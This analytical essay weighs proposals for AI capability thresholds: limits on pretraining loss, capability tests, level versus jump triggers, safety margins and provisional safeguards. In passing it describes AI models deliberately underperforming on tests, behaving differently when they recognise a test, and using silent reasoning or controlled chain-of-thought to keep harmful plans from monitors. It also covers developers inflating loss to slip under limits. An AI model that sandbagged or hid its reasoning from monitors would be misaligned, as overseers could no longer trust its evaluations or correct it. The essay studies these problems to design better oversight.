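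In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki asks that by the time anyone first uses a model in the 0.68–0.70 range, developers have agreed on how to evaluate such models and had critics attack the safety cases for them. Developers would also adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and would then agree on the next one. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

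Pachocki expects new abilities in the range 0.68–0.70, but does not set the first limit there. How soon models reach that range depends on which trend continues. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would need about five or six months at the pace Cotra and Denain found for 2026. At the average pace since 2022, about 0.05 a year, it would need between 14 and 19 months. A company can improve its security much more in a year and a half than in five months.

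The mathematical results are the main reason for Pachocki's urgency. Soon after OpenAI's researchers switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing problems began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

Some evidence also suggests that lower loss makes models harder to oversee. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by OpenAI researchers including Pachocki, found that models with lower pretraining loss can reason better without writing anything down. If a model can plan a harmful action silently, a monitor that reads only written reasoning has less evidence to work with. The researchers call this ability an imperfect proxy for how well people can monitor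 a model. Even so, the finding connects loss to a particular weakness in safeguards, unlike a general correlation with benchmark scores.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4 and called loss an excellent research tool. Researchers can use it, for example, to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan objects to basing a limit on it.

Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief reports Kaplan's figures for GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The later o3, with nearly the same loss as GPT-4o, scores 149. Its 22-point lead over GPT-4o equals about a year and a half of progress at the pace of Anthropic's models before late 2025.

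If developers had agreed in 2023 never to go below a pretraining loss of 0.90, the agreement would still have allowed o1 and o3, and with them the shift to reasoning models. It would probably have blocked GPT-4.5, whose gains came from a larger pretraining run. Epoch AI's capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, during years when OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat.

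Kaplan also expects that if companies cannot lower pretraining loss, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, and "that may be a more dangerous path". The OpenAI study gives one reason to take this seriously, because it found that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write in their chain of thought, which could let a model keep incriminating plans out of it. A limit on loss might therefore slow the growth of silent reasoning while encouraging training that makes written reasoning less trustworthy.

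How much progress would continue under a limit? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, made an estimate from 19 reasoning models whose weights are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and release date:

score = constant + b × loss + c × date.

The value of c, the yearly gain among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models gained 13.3 points a year in total, so about 52% of the progress would have continued with loss held fixed. If a dangerous level were 20 points away, models would reach it in about 35 months with a limit on loss, instead of about 18.

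Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, but isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models. Companies under a limit would probably shift money and researchers to reinforcement learning, as Kaplan predicts, and progress at fixed loss would then be faster than in Ivanov's data. But reinforcement learning might run into diminishing returns without better base models.

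One of the main disagreements about the proposal to limit pretraining perplexity is how much later training can improve a model without better pretraining. Pachocki's table suggests that later methods depend on pretraining, since written reasoning became useful only at GPT-4's level. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for training after pretraining to produce an AI researcher better than any human. That researcher could then probably build still more capable systems despite the limit.

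### A limit that stores up a jump

Lorica notes that Kaplan also worried companies would spend the time below a limit finding better ways to train models. They could not use these improvements in a large pretraining run until developers relaxed the limit or one of them broke it. The next model could then include all the improvements at once.

If the limit lasts a year and research continues at a pace that would otherwise have lowered loss by 0.156, the first model after the limit would make that whole improvement in one step. That is slightly more than the difference in loss between GPT-4 and the model that began solving open problems. A rule meant to give people time to prepare could then end with an abrupt jump. Someone could also steal the unused methods and give them to a developer that had never accepted the limit.

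Larsen and colleagues point out that other ways of slowing AI have the same problem. If companies move compute from capabilities research to safety, they can move it back. If they delay releases, they accumulate stronger models internally. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss, because a delay does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. They would favour it much more if it also restricted the search for better pretraining methods, and if developers raised the limit gradually.

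### Comparing loss between companies

Differences between tokenizers may already distort OpenAI's own trend, and they matter even more when two companies share a limit. Suppose two companies' models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one company's tokenizer divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,200, the average losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67. Under a rule against going below 0.70, the first company could keep training while the second would already be in violation.

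Davidmanheim says that Anthropic is in the second company's position, because its tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Three OpenAI employees answered that OpenAI had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers would be easy. The adjustment would divide each model's total loss on the file by the number of characters. If the file had 4,000 characters, both models would have a loss of 0.20 per character. Davidmanheim still thinks it unfair for a company that wants a common rule to leave its rivals to explain why they need a correction.

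Private test sets are harder to correct for. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, and no formula can convert a result on one codebase into a result on another. Every model has a lower loss on code that follows predictable conventions than on code full of unusual names. A model may also have a lower loss on its own developer's code if it trained on similar material.

Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build one test set for all the companies. Ivanov's study suggests they are right. It measured loss on nine collections of text and code dating from after the models' training cutoffs, and adjusted for tokenizers. Results on web text, code and miscellaneous material agreed closely, so the choice of material made little difference to the 52% figure. But Ivanov could download the models, whereas companies with closed models would have to let the third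 party test base models they do not normally show to anyone.

Until then, Mowshowitz would settle for comparing each company's models with its own earlier ones. That would be enough to show a change in a company's rate of progress, but not to apply the same limit to every company.

Using a common test set would not show how low loss can go, a problem Pachocki lists among the proposal's weaknesses. The next token is always partly a matter of chance, so even a perfect model would have some loss. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes 17% of the removable loss if the lowest possible loss is 0.30, but half of it if the lowest is 0.60. Because nobody currently knows the lowest possible loss, a limit of 0.68 could represent a modest step or a very large one.

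### Making a strong model look weak

A limit gives developers a reason to make their models score badly, and loss is easy to worsen without making a model less capable. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z because it gives every token containing one a probability of zero. Its loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable.

An auditor would notice an infinite loss, but a developer could raise the loss by a less noticeable amount. If a model gives one token in every 1,000 a probability of e^(−60), those tokens add 0.06 to its average loss. That is enough to raise the loss from 0.70 to 0.76, and the model would predict the other 999 tokens as well as before. A developer could also make the model less confident without changing which token it ranks first, which would raise its loss but leave its accuracy the same.

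Larsen and colleagues would have technical auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to see whether its predictions quickly recover. That should expose the crudest tricks. Some cases would remain unclear, because a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to change its tokenizer, even if that worsens its loss.

Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks developers could easily raise a model's pretraining loss while barely reducing the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim agrees that doing this deliberately would be simple, but thinks most other plausible measures are even easier to manipulate.

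### Capability scores

A capability test can measure something much closer to the harm than compute or pretraining loss, neither of which can show how much a model helps an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. If 10% succeed without the model and 40% with it, the model has quadrupled their chance of success.

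But this evidence comes late. Evaluators need a model that people can use, and a study with human volunteers takes time to arrange. Developers can measure loss throughout pretraining and stop the run when the loss reaches an agreed value. They can also test early checkpoints for dangerous abilities, but a checkpoint that has had no reinforcement learning may do badly at tasks that the finished model will do easily.

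Capability tests also become less informative as models improve. The title of METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". Once every new model scores 98% or 99% on a benchmark, the scores can show that all of them have passed a threshold of 80%, but not which ones are far beyond it. Evaluators then have to build a harder test and decide which score on it corresponds to the old threshold. Pretraining loss has no maximum score, although it can't fall below some unknown minimum.

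Scores also depend heavily on elicitation, meaning how well testers draw out a model's abilities. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on three benchmarks of programming, hacking and AI research. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold could test its model with poor tools. The model may also behave differently if it recognises the test, and Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests as loss falls.

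Scores from different capability indices also may not be comparable. Kaplan's scores of 127 and 149 are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which uses hundreds of benchmarks, most internal. A reference page called *Epoch AI* explains that few results link this private data to the public data, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. A boundary at 150 on one index could be stricter or looser than a boundary at 150 on the other. Outside evaluators could solve this by giving every company's models the same tests with the same tools.

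### A warning that does not name the danger

Loss is attractive as a trigger partly because it changes more smoothly than most benchmark scores. But the metric experiments showed that a smooth measure can hide an abrupt change in what a model can do. Developers can therefore use a limit on loss to decide when to be careful, but not what to look for.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection on the day Pachocki's essay appeared, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. He says that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. The table supports this, because Pachocki matched abilities to losses after OpenAI had seen what its models could do, and he names no ability for the next range.

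The objection is strong against any claim that 0.70 marks the start of a known danger. A developer cannot write a test for an ability that nobody has imagined, and a filter for biological questions would not help if the new ability were persuasion. The objection is weaker against using loss to decide when to be cautious. Better security for a model's weights, restricted access and closer monitoring help against many dangers, and a company can prepare them without knowing which danger will come first.

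Developers could also fill in some of the table beforehand for dangers that people can already describe. Snell and colleagues estimated the loss at which models begin to succeed at a task by fine-tuning weaker models on it. A company could do this for writing exploits and publish the predicted loss before training its next model. If the ability then appeared much earlier than predicted, the company would know not to rely on its other predictions.

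### Combining the measures

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about loss, but neither would rely on it alone. Pachocki's limits would use "other measurements" as well as perplexity, and the proposal includes evaluations and safety cases. Kaplan wants a complete scheme to make up for the weaknesses of loss. According to the Rupture Brief, Kaplan's post discusses both evaluators inside the companies and independent testers, and suggests that scrutiny by regulators might deter manipulation. Pachocki does not say who would judge whether a company had reached a limit or a monitoring milestone. Larsen and colleagues' support depends partly on a reasonable third party making that judgment.

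The measures suit different stages of a model's development. Before training, planned compute can show which runs are large enough to need outside evaluators. During pretraining, reaching an agreed loss can be the signal to stop, strengthen security and fine-tune the model to look for dangerous abilities. Pretraining loss gives no warning once reinforcement learning starts, so the developer would then have to test the model's capabilities at regular intervals. Those tests would be a better basis for a risk category than loss, because only they distinguish a model that can break into a hospital network from one that is just good at predicting code.

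This arrangement would have caught o3 only through the tests during reinforcement learning. It would also miss a model trained with little compute unless the rules could cover it another way, such as through the European Commission's power to designate a model. If evaluators found no dangerous ability at a loss of 0.70, the companies would still need to agree on whether training could resume. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone yet knows how to produce strong evidence that resuming is safe, and would prefer limits on companies' compute or mandatory delays before deployment.

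On November 30, Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published an essay calling, in less specific terms, for shared safety standards. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". But they gave no figure at which developers should stop, so a rival that wanted to do the same could not tell from the essay when to pause. They also named no outside body to check that developers had stopped.

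## Triggering on a surprise compared with triggering on a level

The fourth premise of the argument for reclassification is that current triggers would miss an abrupt jump or respond too late. Whichever measure developers and regulators choose, they need a rule for when to move a model into a stricter category. A level rule moves a model when it reaches a dangerous level of capability, and a jump rule moves it when its score is far above the earlier trend. Under a combined rule, a score far above the trend forces a new assessment, but the level found in that assessment decides the category.

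Suppose again that the stricter category begins at 130:

| Result | Level rule | Jump rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 115, score 125 | Stays | Moves up | Stays, unless new tests put it at 130 or more |
| Forecast 130, score 130 | Moves up | Stays | Moves up |
| Forecast 115, score 135 | Moves up | Moves up | Moves up |
| One benchmark far too high by luck | Stays | Moves up | Stays, after extra tests |

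The level rule and the combined rule differ only in when and how thoroughly someone tests the model. Whether the fourth premise is true therefore depends on how well a level rule handles a jump that happens between two tests.

### How early a level rule has to act

A level rule first needs a point at which danger begins. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose working backwards from a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a given harm may be. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a safe landing may happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Estimates of risk from AI are much less reliable, so the paper recommends using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions on the latter. It would use compute only to identify models that need a closer look.

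As an invented example, suppose a regulator will accept one extra catastrophic attack every 10,000 years and expects 20 groups a year to attempt one with a model's help. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 200,000. If safeguards stop 99% of the attempts, the limit rises to 1 in 2,000. The danger line is the score at which a model without safeguards would reach the 1 in 200,000 limit.

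The developer has to act some distance below that line, because models keep improving between tests and while it prepares safeguards:

safety margin = yearly growth × (months between tests + months of preparation) / 12 + jump allowance.

At 29 points a year, roughly the recent pace on Anthropic's index, a score rises about 12 points over three months between tests and two months of preparation. Allowing another 10 points for a jump brings the safety margin to 22. If danger begins at 150, the developer has to act at 128.

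The worst case is a model that scores just under 128 on a test. Over the next three months, ordinary growth adds 7 points and a jump adds 10, so the next test gives about 145. Newer models gain 5 more points while the developer prepares safeguards, and the safeguards are ready just as the score reaches 150. Without the jump allowance, the developer would act only at 138, and the same growth and jump could take a model from just under 138 to about 155 before anyone tested it again. The fourth premise is correct about a level rule with no jump allowance.

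Past surprises are the best guide to how large the allowance should be. By Anthropic's figures, Claude Mythos Preview scored about 6 points above the trend of the company's earlier models, so an allowance of 10 points would have covered it. If forecasting errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, about one release in 44 would beat its forecast by more than 10 points. But no developer has released enough models to know how often much larger surprises happen.

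The margin also depends on the pace of progress and on how quickly the developer can prepare safeguards. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year on its public index after September 2024. At that pace the margin would be about 16 points. If progress stayed at 29 points a year but safeguards took six months instead of two, the margin would be 32 points. The four extra months add about as much to the margin as the whole jump allowance.

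A developer also has to avoid counting a jump twice. The higher estimate of the speed-up at Mythos Preview, 4.3 times in *Overview*, implies a gain of about 67 points a year, or 28 points in five months. Most of that gain comes from the jump itself, so adding another 10 points for a jump would overstate the danger. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was within about a point of the old trend.

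A margin of 22 points is large. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relationship still held, 22 points would be a 21-fold difference in time horizon. A developer that expected danger from models able to do 40-hour tasks would have to act once models could do two-hour tasks. If no jump came, its safeguards would be ready four to seven months before anyone needed them.

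The calculation works only on a scale where the ability rises fairly gradually. On the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, the success rate went from 0% to 100% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so no margin based on that rate would have given any warning. The developer would have to base the margin on a measure such as the reliability of separate steps, and add a few points for measurement error and for abilities that testers failed to bring out.

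### Stopping and testing during training

The growth terms assume that the developer keeps improving its models while it prepares safeguards. If it pauses instead, the margin it needs falls by about 5 points, to 17. A developer willing to pause can therefore let its models get closer to the danger line.

Testing during training can reduce the margin further. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests requiring assessments partway through a training run, which can last several months, so that a dangerous ability does not spread or grow before anyone notices it. Suppose a developer tests often enough that its model never gains more than 4 points between checkpoints, and pauses the run as soon as a score reaches the action line. A 4-point margin would then cover both growth and jumps, but not errors in the tests, which could be large for checkpoints that have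 had little reinforcement learning.

If researchers find internal progress measures for dangerous abilities, as they have for grokking, a developer could use them to decide when to test checkpoints more often. Until then, a developer can't use such measures to justify a smaller margin.

Tests also have to continue after release, because users find new prompts and tools. Anderljung and colleagues suggest repeating a light version of the risk assessment about every three months and keeping the ability to withdraw a model quickly. Keeping that ability rules out publishing the weights until publication appears safe.

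### Where a jump rule goes wrong

A jump rule compares results with forecasts, and with enough comparisons some will look surprising by chance. Suppose a developer uses 20 independent benchmarks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a model with no real jump,

chance of at least one alarm = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

After four such releases, the chance of at least one false alarm is 98%. Even if one release in ten contained a real jump and the rule caught every one, only about one in seven of the releases that set off an alarm would contain a real jump.

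The developer could demand stronger evidence by allowing each benchmark only a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, which would bring the total chance back to about 5%. But the rule would then miss more real jumps. If a model's true gain on one benchmark beat the forecast by 2.5 times the typical error, the chance of noticing it on that benchmark would fall from about 80% to 38%.

Real benchmarks overlap, so false alarms tend to come together and the true chance of at least one is lower than 64%. A better remedy is to make fewer comparisons. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks, so one comparison can replace 20. But a general index could hide a jump in a single dangerous skill. To check Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index and found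 a major advance in writing exploits. With one index for each of four dangers, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 19%.

The choice of baseline causes more trouble. A model that gains 7 points in six months is on Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models, but 4 points above its trend for other models, which is 6 points a year. Baselines also change when researchers revise their tests. METR's original trend had time horizons doubling every seven months, and as *METR Time Horizons* explains, the early evidence of a faster pace came from only six data points. METR later added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its estimate of the pace rose. Suppose a model's horizon grows from 4 hours to 13 in six months. The model seems to have jumped if the baseline is the original trend, which predicts about 7 hours, but it is on trend if horizons double every three and a half months.

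Like a jump rule, a level rule needs an estimate of the trend, in this case to set its margin. If the estimate is wrong, the developer acts too early or too late, but two models with the same score still belong in the same category. A jump rule can put them in different categories because their developers have different histories. It would also ignore any approach to the danger line that forecasters expected, whether fast or slow.

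Outsiders would struggle to check a claim that a model was on trend, just as they cannot check much of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic. A developer could also avoid setting off the trigger by forecasting large capability gains, so a regulator would have to compare earlier forecasts with later results.

Releasing many small updates is another way to avoid the rule. Suppose the rule applies when a model beats its forecast by 8 points. A developer with a model 12 points above forecast could release three versions a few weeks apart, each adding only 4 of those points. To prevent this, the rule can compare each version with a fixed reference model, so that small gains add up. For cybersecurity, Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) similarly suggests using compute as a first filter, then comparing the model with a reference model to see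 whether the relevant capabilities have changed materially.

Small steps can be useful. To avoid large jumps, Anderljung and colleagues suggest limiting each training run to some multiple of the compute used for the largest model known to be safe, adjusted for better algorithms. If the multiple were four, the largest safe model had taken 10²⁶ operations and algorithms had since become three times as efficient, the next run could use about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer would then test the result before taking another step. Releasing a finished model in stages doesn't have this benefit, because the model already has its full abilities and could be stolen from the company.

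### Surprise as evidence about untested abilities

The best argument for counting surprise is that a model may have abilities nobody has tested. Anderljung and colleagues argue that people can ask a general-purpose model to do so many things that testing them all is nearly impossible. Users keep finding new abilities and faults after release. For example, years after GPT-3 came out, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

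When a developer assumes an untested ability is absent, it is forecasting, perhaps from the model's size, training and results on related tasks. If the same kind of reasoning has just failed badly on an ability the developer did test, it may also have failed on abilities it didn't test.

A hypothetical example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a developer's forecasts are good, with a typical error of 3 points, and a 10% chance that they are poor, with a typical error of 10 points. A new model then scores 10 points above its forecast. If errors follow a bell curve, an error of about that size is 47 times as likely with poor forecasts as with good ones, so the chance that the forecasts are poor rises from 10% to 84%.

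Suppose also that the chance that the model has an undiscovered dangerous ability is 1% when forecasts are good and 10% when they are poor. The surprise then raises the overall chance from 1.9% to 8.6%. That is a strong reason to look for such an ability, although the model probably still doesn't have one.

This argument applies most strongly to abilities that the developer had forecast in the same way. A surprise on a hacking index is a good reason to doubt other forecasts about hacking, but a weaker reason to doubt that the model is bad at laboratory work. A surprise on a general index is a reason to doubt more of the safety evidence, but different dangers can still call for different decisions. Mythos Preview's general score was well above trend, yet Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons. According to *Overview*, the company thought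 the model lacked the open-ended scientific reasoning needed for truly new work.

The argument also applies to unexpectedly low results. A score 10 points below the forecast is as much evidence that the developer's forecasts are unreliable as a score 10 points above it. The model's tools may have been faulty, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. A rule based on failed forecasts should therefore require new tests after a large error in either direction, whereas a jump rule would ignore the low score.

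### Restricting too early or too late

Whether an 8.6% chance is enough to justify restrictions depends on the cost of each mistake. If R is the cost of restricting a harmless model and H is the cost of failing to restrict a dangerous one, restriction is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above

R / (R + H).

If acting late is ten times as bad as restricting needlessly, the developer should restrict the model when the probability that restrictions are needed exceeds 9.1%, and the surprise alone isn't quite enough to reach that threshold. If acting late is 50 times as bad, the threshold falls to 2.0%, and the surprise is more than enough. Two people who agree on all the evidence could still disagree about whether to restrict the model.

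Other industries accept far less risk when an accident could be very large. Koessler and colleagues give the example of the Dutch nuclear industry, which accepts a yearly chance of one in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, but only one in a billion, or 10,000 times less, for one that kills a thousand. They also argue for a larger margin of safety when harm is irreversible, so a stricter rule would suit biological weapons better than small-scale fraud.

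Needless restriction also does harm. Anderljung and colleagues warn that regulation can slow useful innovation, burden small companies, concentrate power and hold back safety research. A model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the people who would repair it. Restricting such a model may leave some systems less secure, unless defenders get access first.

OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2 because it did not know what the model could do or what effect text on demand would have. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but that does not show that caution was a mistake, and Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, still considers the worry reasonable at the time. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it would have given attackers previously unknown ways into every major operating system and browser. A rule triggered by a capability level would have covered Mythos Preview but not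 GPT-2.

Somebody also has to choose the ratio between the two costs. *The Threshold Problem* (Freese, 2026) calls this choice a political judgement, because the people who would suffer the harm may not be those who benefit, and the person doing the calculation may have billions invested in going ahead. Koessler and colleagues likewise think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. They see an advantage in setting the limit beforehand, because a company that has already built a model has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable. The limit also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates, so they suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors.

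### Provisional safeguards

A developer doesn't have to choose immediately between leaving a model where it is and moving it permanently. It can apply some safeguards while it runs new tests, and drop them if the results are reassuring. In the invented example, the decision at each stage would be:

| Stage | Chance of an undiscovered dangerous ability | Restrict if late action costs 10 times as much? | Restrict if it costs 50 times as much? |
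|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surprise | 1.9% | No | No |
| After the surprise | 8.6% | No | Yes |
| After a clear result from tests that find 80% of such abilities | 1.8% | No | No |
| After a clear result from tests that find 50% | 4.5% | No | Yes |

For someone who uses the higher ratio, the surprise justifies temporary safeguards, and passing a good set of tests justifies removing them, but passing a weak set does not. The developer therefore has to estimate how often its tests would find a dangerous ability, for example by trying them on a model deliberately trained to have one.

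Anderljung and colleagues proposed a similar intermediate class in 2023, for models with no discovered severe risk but notable uncertainty. Their example is an assistant that can read and summarise scientific literature as well as a person but cannot produce new ideas. The developer would monitor the model carefully and keep its weights from high-risk parties. If no clear evidence of danger had appeared after a period such as 12 months, the model could move to the class with no severe risk.

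Twelve months without an incident is useful evidence only if people have been looking for problems. At the recent pace of progress, a model may also be obsolete before its year of provisional status ends. It would be better to set a deadline for specific tests, perhaps two months away, and to let the safeguards lapse only if those tests find no problems. If the developer misses the deadline, the safeguards should stay, so that it can't escape them by testing slowly.

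The opposite danger is that temporary safeguards become permanent because nobody wants to be responsible for lifting them. The developer could reduce this risk by stating in advance which results would be good enough to lift them, and by asking someone outside the team to review any extension. Koessler and colleagues suggest comparable steps for a model that exceeds a risk threshold. The company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run extra in-depth tests with outside evaluators, but exceeding the threshold would not by itself determine whether the model may go ahead.

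A developer can also provisionally list a capability before any model has it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy under which the company would list capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but that it could not yet set thresholds for. Anthropic would investigate these capabilities and set the thresholds in a later version of the policy. If a model then made a surprising gain in a listed capability, its testers would at least know where to start testing.

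Provisional safeguards should be measures the developer can apply quickly and undo later, such as limiting access to the most sensitive functions, monitoring use more closely and delaying the release of weights. Delaying the weights matters most, because the developer cannot recall them once others have downloaded them.
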